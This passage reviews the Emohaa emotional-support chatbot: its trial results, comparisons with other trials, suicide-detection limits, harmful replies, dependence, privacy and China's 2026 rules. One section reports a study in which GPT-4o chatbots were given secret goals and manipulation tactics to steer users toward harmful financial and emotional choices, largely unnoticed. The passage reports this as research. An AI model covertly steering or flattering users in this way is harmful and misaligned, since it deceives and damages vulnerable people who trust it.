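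The 69 Emohaa users who completed the trial were fairly positive about CBT-Bot. In the survey by Sabour and colleagues, 81% rated its functionality at least 7 out of 10, 68% rated its exercises that highly, and 71% would recommend it. Their complaints included bugs (14 people), unclear instructions (12) and too few exercises or options (11). One user lost all their progress by accidentally closing the app.

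Users liked ES-Bot less. Of its 31 raters, 77% considered it a suitable chatting partner and 61% would recommend it, but only 58% said it made them feel heard. Ten found the conversations rigid and eight reported irrelevant replies. The bot's short memory was probably one cause, as the researchers suggested. All these percentages leave out the 73 Emohaa users who dropped out and may well have liked it less.

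### Emohaa beside other chatbot trials

The best-known later trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Its developers trained it on simulated therapy dialogues written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist, whereas ESConv's supporters were crowdworkers. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders through advertisements on Meta's platforms, as described in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, PHQ-9 scores fell over four weeks by 6.13 points among the 106 people with Therabot and by 2.63 among the 104 on a waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is larger than Emohaa's, but Therabot's participants had more severe symptoms and so more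 room to improve.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the Therabot trial the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Whether it was first depends on the definition of therapy, since one of the Emohaa groups had used a generative support bot by 2022. Staff supervising Therabot stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies such as those that gave medical advice, according to Sohn, Ha and colleagues in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*.

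That 2026 meta-analysis combines results from 39 trials, including Emohaa's. It measures effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). Chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 and anxiety by 0.28, which are small effects. For depression, the effect was 0.64 in people with clinical conditions, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in non-clinical samples, which was indistinguishable from zero. Sohn and colleagues placed Emohaa in the non-clinical category. They judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mostly because participants rated their own symptoms.

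Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found a larger effect on depression, 0.55, across trials of CBT chatbots for people with at least mild symptoms. This may be partly because Gong's team compared how much each group changed, while Sohn's compared final scores. The choice matters a lot for Emohaa, whose users improved by 2.3 points relative to the waiting list but finished only 1.0 point (about 0.18 standard deviations) below it because they had started out worse. Average dropout in Gong's review was 22%, less than half of Emohaa's. The reviewers judged that 25 of 29 trials adequately described how they randomised people, but Emohaa's was not one of them.

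A third review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), pooled ten trials, including Emohaa's. Like the Emohaa article, it found an effect on depression (0.40) but none on anxiety. All three reviews used Emohaa's intention-to-treat results where they could, so they include figures that are inconsistent with the preprint, though one trial is unlikely to change their averages much.

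These averages don't show how much Emohaa's own design contributed. The Emohaa trial lacked a comparison with a general chatbot, which Kuta, Novak and colleagues made in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 147 adults to an AI therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbot groups did better on the PHQ-9 than the group without one, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations, with no significant difference between the two. The trial was a small pilot and could have missed a modest difference. Still, a general chatbot with no special training in therapy did about as well as one designed for it, so Emohaa's advantage over a waiting list is weak evidence that its CBT exercises or its training on ESConv helped.

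## Safety and ethics of chatbots for psychological support

### The shortage of care

A small average benefit can justify offering a chatbot if it does little harm and reaches people who would otherwise get no help. Sabour and colleagues made this case for Emohaa. They cited a survey in which 16.57% of Chinese adults had had a mental disorder other than dementia at some point in their lives. China had an estimated 36,610 psychiatrists in 2018, or 2.6 per 100,000 people. Stigma and the fear of burdening others also discourage people from seeking help. Of the 69 Emohaa users who finished the trial, 60 had never had psychological counselling.

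The shortage makes it more reasonable that the trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, because for many people the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. This argument is weaker for people with severe illness, who may need a diagnosis, medication or a hospital bed, and the trial's average participant was only mildly depressed. A chatbot could still free up professionals by helping with milder problems, provided it identifies users who need to be referred.

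### Messages about suicide

Emohaa tries to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in messages to ES-Bot, using a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model that developers can train to sort text. If the classifier finds such signs, Emohaa gives the user contact details for the relevant authorities. Neither version of the Emohaa paper mentions alerting a member of staff. Both describe the classifier only for ES-Bot, although CBT-Bot users also write diary entries.

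Such a classifier can miss messages that express suicidal thoughts and wrongly flag others. Suppose users send 10,000 messages, 20 of which express suicidal thoughts. A classifier that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would miss 2 messages and raise about 200 false alarms.

| Hypothetical messages | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
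| Anything else | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |

This classifier is right about 98% of the time, but only 18 of its 218 warnings (8%) are correct. A program that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time and miss everyone at risk, so developers need to report missed cases and false alarms separately. Making the classifier more sensitive reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. This is usually worthwhile when a false alarm only makes a phone number appear, though someone who has described ordinary sadness may feel dismissed.

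Sabour and colleagues published neither rate for Emohaa's classifier, and they didn't say what data they trained it on or how often it flagged a message during the trial. The trial was a poor test of the classifier because they had excluded people who seemed at risk of suicide. The staff's checks every three days were too slow for an emergency.

Both bots were also open to the public on WeChat. The 2023 article does not describe any screening there, so people like those excluded from the trial could have used the bots.

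In Tsinghua University's feature, Huang said that chatbots should for now operate under human supervision and that the group puts great emphasis on detecting early signs of depression and suicidal thinking. The feature calls the results promising but gives no figures. Supervision is fairly practical. At three minutes per flagged message, a person could review all 218 in the example in about 11 hours, far less time than holding the conversations would take, but would not see the two that the classifier missed.

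### Harmful and unqualified replies

A chatbot's reply can be dangerous without containing anything offensive. For example, "Good for you, keep going" is fine to say to someone training for a race but dangerous to say to someone who has stopped eating. The CoAI group studied this problem before it built Emohaa. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) presents DiaSafety, a dataset of chatbot replies whose safety depends on what the user has just said.

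Two of its categories are especially relevant to psychological support. In "risk ignorance", the chatbot overlooks a danger to the user's mental or physical health, as in the example about eating. In "unauthorized expertise", it gives advice that requires a professional qualification, such as telling an anxious user to double their sedative dose. For this second category, the dataset concentrates on medicine.

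To avoid risk ignorance, a chatbot has to remember what the user has said, which was difficult for ES-Bot because its memory was short. If someone mentioned an overdose early in a conversation and later asked how to get to sleep, ES-Bot might answer the second message with no record of the first.

Unauthorized expertise is harder to avoid in emotional support, because two of ESConv's strategies are making suggestions and giving information. Liu and colleagues illustrate "information" with a supporter who says research has found that sleeping well before an exam helps students perform better. That is harmless, but a model could recommend a sleeping pill in the same way, and the strategy label would be equally correct. Checking the content of suggestions separately from the strategy is more sensible than banning all advice, which would make the chatbot much less useful. ESConv's labels can't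 be used for this check.

In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues wrote that some kinds of support may be too risky for a machine. They left out insight and challenging partly for this reason, and described their work as a step towards systems that offer "reasonably modest levels of support". Emohaa then used the data in a product with a more ambitious aim, reducing depression and anxiety.

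DiaSafety was still in use in 2025, when *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, a paper on detecting conversations that gradually become harmful, tested its method on the parts of the dataset related to emotional and mental health. The paper gives the dataset's size as 10,000 dialogues and notes that merely going along with the user in them can be a safety failure. It also uses MinorBench, a set of innocently worded harmful requests that tests protections for children.

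Newer models write more coherently than ES-Bot but aren't necessarily safe. The staff supervising Therabot, for example, still had to correct some of its replies. Lee and colleagues reviewed research on large language models for mental health and found continuing concerns about safety and reliability, including invented information and a lack of grounding in the field. They noted that many real services still use scripted or older systems because their behaviour is easier to predict. Their review excluded studies of clinical effectiveness and user experience, so it can't show how often patients receive harmful replies. The Emohaa papers don't report this rate for ES-Bot either.

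### Dependence

Huang said in a Tsinghua University feature that the group's chatbots should help people identify their problems, find solutions and get on better with others, rather than make them dependent on the chatbot. He accepted that it was not yet clear how to monitor this. He also said the team was working towards a "more interactive and intimate experience", which could easily make users more dependent.

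The Emohaa trial didn't test whether the CoAI group achieved its aim, because the questionnaires didn't measure loneliness or time spent with other people. Participants had to use Emohaa every day, so the trial also couldn't show whether people would choose to use it too much. In the survey afterwards, 21 of the 31 people who rated ES-Bot considered it suitable for emotional companionship and support.

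Lingxin's later products, such as the characters on AiU, were openly companions. A company selling companionship benefits when users keep coming back, whereas people may stop using a support tool once it has helped them. This incentive is a reason to look for harm, but it is not evidence that Lingxin's products caused any.

Some Chinese children seem to prefer AI to people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 60% had used AI and over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The survey doesn't show that AI made them withdraw. Children who already find other people difficult may turn to AI, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both the withdrawal and the AI use. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving some people access to an AI companion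 and tracking friendships and loneliness over months.

Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available, patient and compliant. Other experts warned that getting used to conversation without conflict could weaken people's ability to handle real relationships. Both claims are plausible, but Xinhua gives no measurements to support them.

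The argument for companion chatbots is that some users have nobody else to talk to, and the Tsinghua feature presents Emohaa's open conversations as a help for isolated people. But a chatbot could both comfort someone on a bad evening and, over a year, replace calls they would have made to friends, and three weeks is too short to tell whether that happens.

### Manipulation

A chatbot that people trust with their problems is also in a good position to influence them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 233 people (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). Huang was one of the senior researchers, and two team members worked for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

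Each participant considered three invented situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional situations, the good option was dealing with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were avoiding it, venting without reflecting and blaming oneself.

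Participants rated all four options out of 10, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The researchers randomly gave them one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o and all supplied with the participant's personality test results:

- a neutral chatbot, with instructions to act in the user's interest;
- a manipulative one, with a secret goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. Its instructions awarded 100 points for success, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one;
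- a manipulative one with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

| Decision and change | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
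| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures. The effect size in the paper, 0.68, matches the table's figures, so the abstract is probably wrong.)

The manipulative chatbots more than tripled harmful switches in emotional decisions and roughly doubled them in financial ones. The list of tactics made little difference to what people chose. Sabour and colleagues cited this to defend publishing their chatbot instructions, even though the instructions could help people with bad intentions. They argued that the danger lies mainly in the hidden goal, which anyone could write.

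In the emotional situations, 86.4% of participants found the manipulative chatbot helpful, against 87.1% for the neutral one. Only 8.1% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, or 9.7% when the chatbot had the list of tactics. The researchers concluded that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation but hadn't asked them about it directly, so some may have suspected it without saying so.

Some of the manipulative chatbot's replies in emotional conversations fitted none of the listed tactics. These replies mostly reassured users and reinforced what they already believed. Reassurance is also one of ESConv's support strategies, so a reviewer reading a single message from an emotional support chatbot may be unable to tell whether it is meant to comfort the user or to steer them.

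The experiment shows that a chatbot with harmful instructions can change people's stated preferences, at least for a few minutes, but not that companies give such instructions. The situations were hypothetical, and the team had excluded people with mental health conditions, so the size of the effect on users in real distress is unknown. There was also no group without a chatbot, so some of the 12.8% who switched to a harmful option after talking to the neutral chatbot may have changed their minds on their own.

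### Privacy and consent

Liu and colleagues told the ESConv crowdworkers what the study was for and how they would use the data, paid them a reasonable hourly wage and obtained approval from an ethics board. Their ethics statement doesn't mention removing identifying details from the conversations, which they released to other researchers.

Participants in the Emohaa trial gave written consent. Sabour and colleagues told them that taking part was voluntary and anonymous, and that they should not give the chatbot their names, addresses or dates of birth. The researchers anonymised the data, stored it securely and offered it to other researchers on request.

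These precautions were sensible, but people can be recognisable without their names. Work came up in 20% of the conversations with ES-Bot, friends in 9.2% and children in 7.7%. An account of a manager, a divorce and a child's illness might identify someone to anyone who knows them. The promise also conflicts with making chatbots more personal, as the group later tried to do with PAL, because a chatbot that remembers people has to store more about them.

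A commercial service adds risks in how it handles users' conversations. Unlike a trial, which has an end date and an ethics board, a company may keep conversations for years, share them with partners or train new models on them, as CharacterGLM's developers did with early users' chats. A company can also be acquired, as Lingxin reportedly was, and the new owner, which users did not choose, may then control their records.

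### China's rules

Five Chinese government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarizes their requirements article by article. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction, including companionship and support. Customer service, education and research tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. A public version of ES-Bot would almost certainly be covered, but it is less clear whether CBT-Bot's scripted exercises would be.

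Providers must now do more in a crisis than show a phone number. If a user expresses extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* says the December 2025 draft also required providers to pass suicide and self-harm cases to human operators. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final version does not mention that requirement.

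Contacting a relative could save a life, but a false alarm could reveal to a user's parents something the user had hoped to keep private. Providers must also ask users for their age and an emergency contact, which makes it hard to offer the anonymity promised in the Emohaa trial. People who avoid ordinary care because of stigma may be less willing to confide in such a chatbot.

Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact or encourage addiction, and they may not flatter users excessively or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. They must remind users how long they have been chatting after every two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up saying that the content comes from AI when someone shows signs of dependence. Users must be able to leave easily, without the chatbot trying to keep them talking. The law professor Chen Liang predicts in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*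 (Guo, 2026) that the rules will push companies away from maximising immersion and time spent. A reminder every two hours seems unlikely to do that alone, since a person could use a chatbot for 90 minutes every night and never see one.

The strictest rules concern minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must also try to identify minors and give them a special mode with time limits and reminders that the character isn't real. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of their child's use, block characters and limit spending.

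The measures also address some of the privacy problems. Providers must let users copy and delete their chat histories. Unless the law provides otherwise, providers need a user's explicit consent to share conversations with third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those conversations.

Before launching a service, a provider must send the authorities a safety assessment that covers how the provider identifies users in extreme situations. It must do another when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments could reveal the error rates that the Emohaa papers left out, although Latham & Watkins do not mention any duty to publish the assessments. The fines are at most RMB200,000 (about $30,000), and only when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. That maximum is less than 0.03% of the 2025 revenue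 of Lingxin's owner, Zhipu, so the authorities' power to shut down a service is a more serious threat.

The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) support closer regulation but consider the measures too crude. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they criticise the measures for using a single standard to decide which users are vulnerable, and propose also considering users' mental condition. The measures give special protection to minors and older people, so a severely depressed 30-year-old gets only the general safeguards. Considering mental condition would help such users, but providers would first have to identify them, either by asking for a diagnosis or by inferring one from private conversations.
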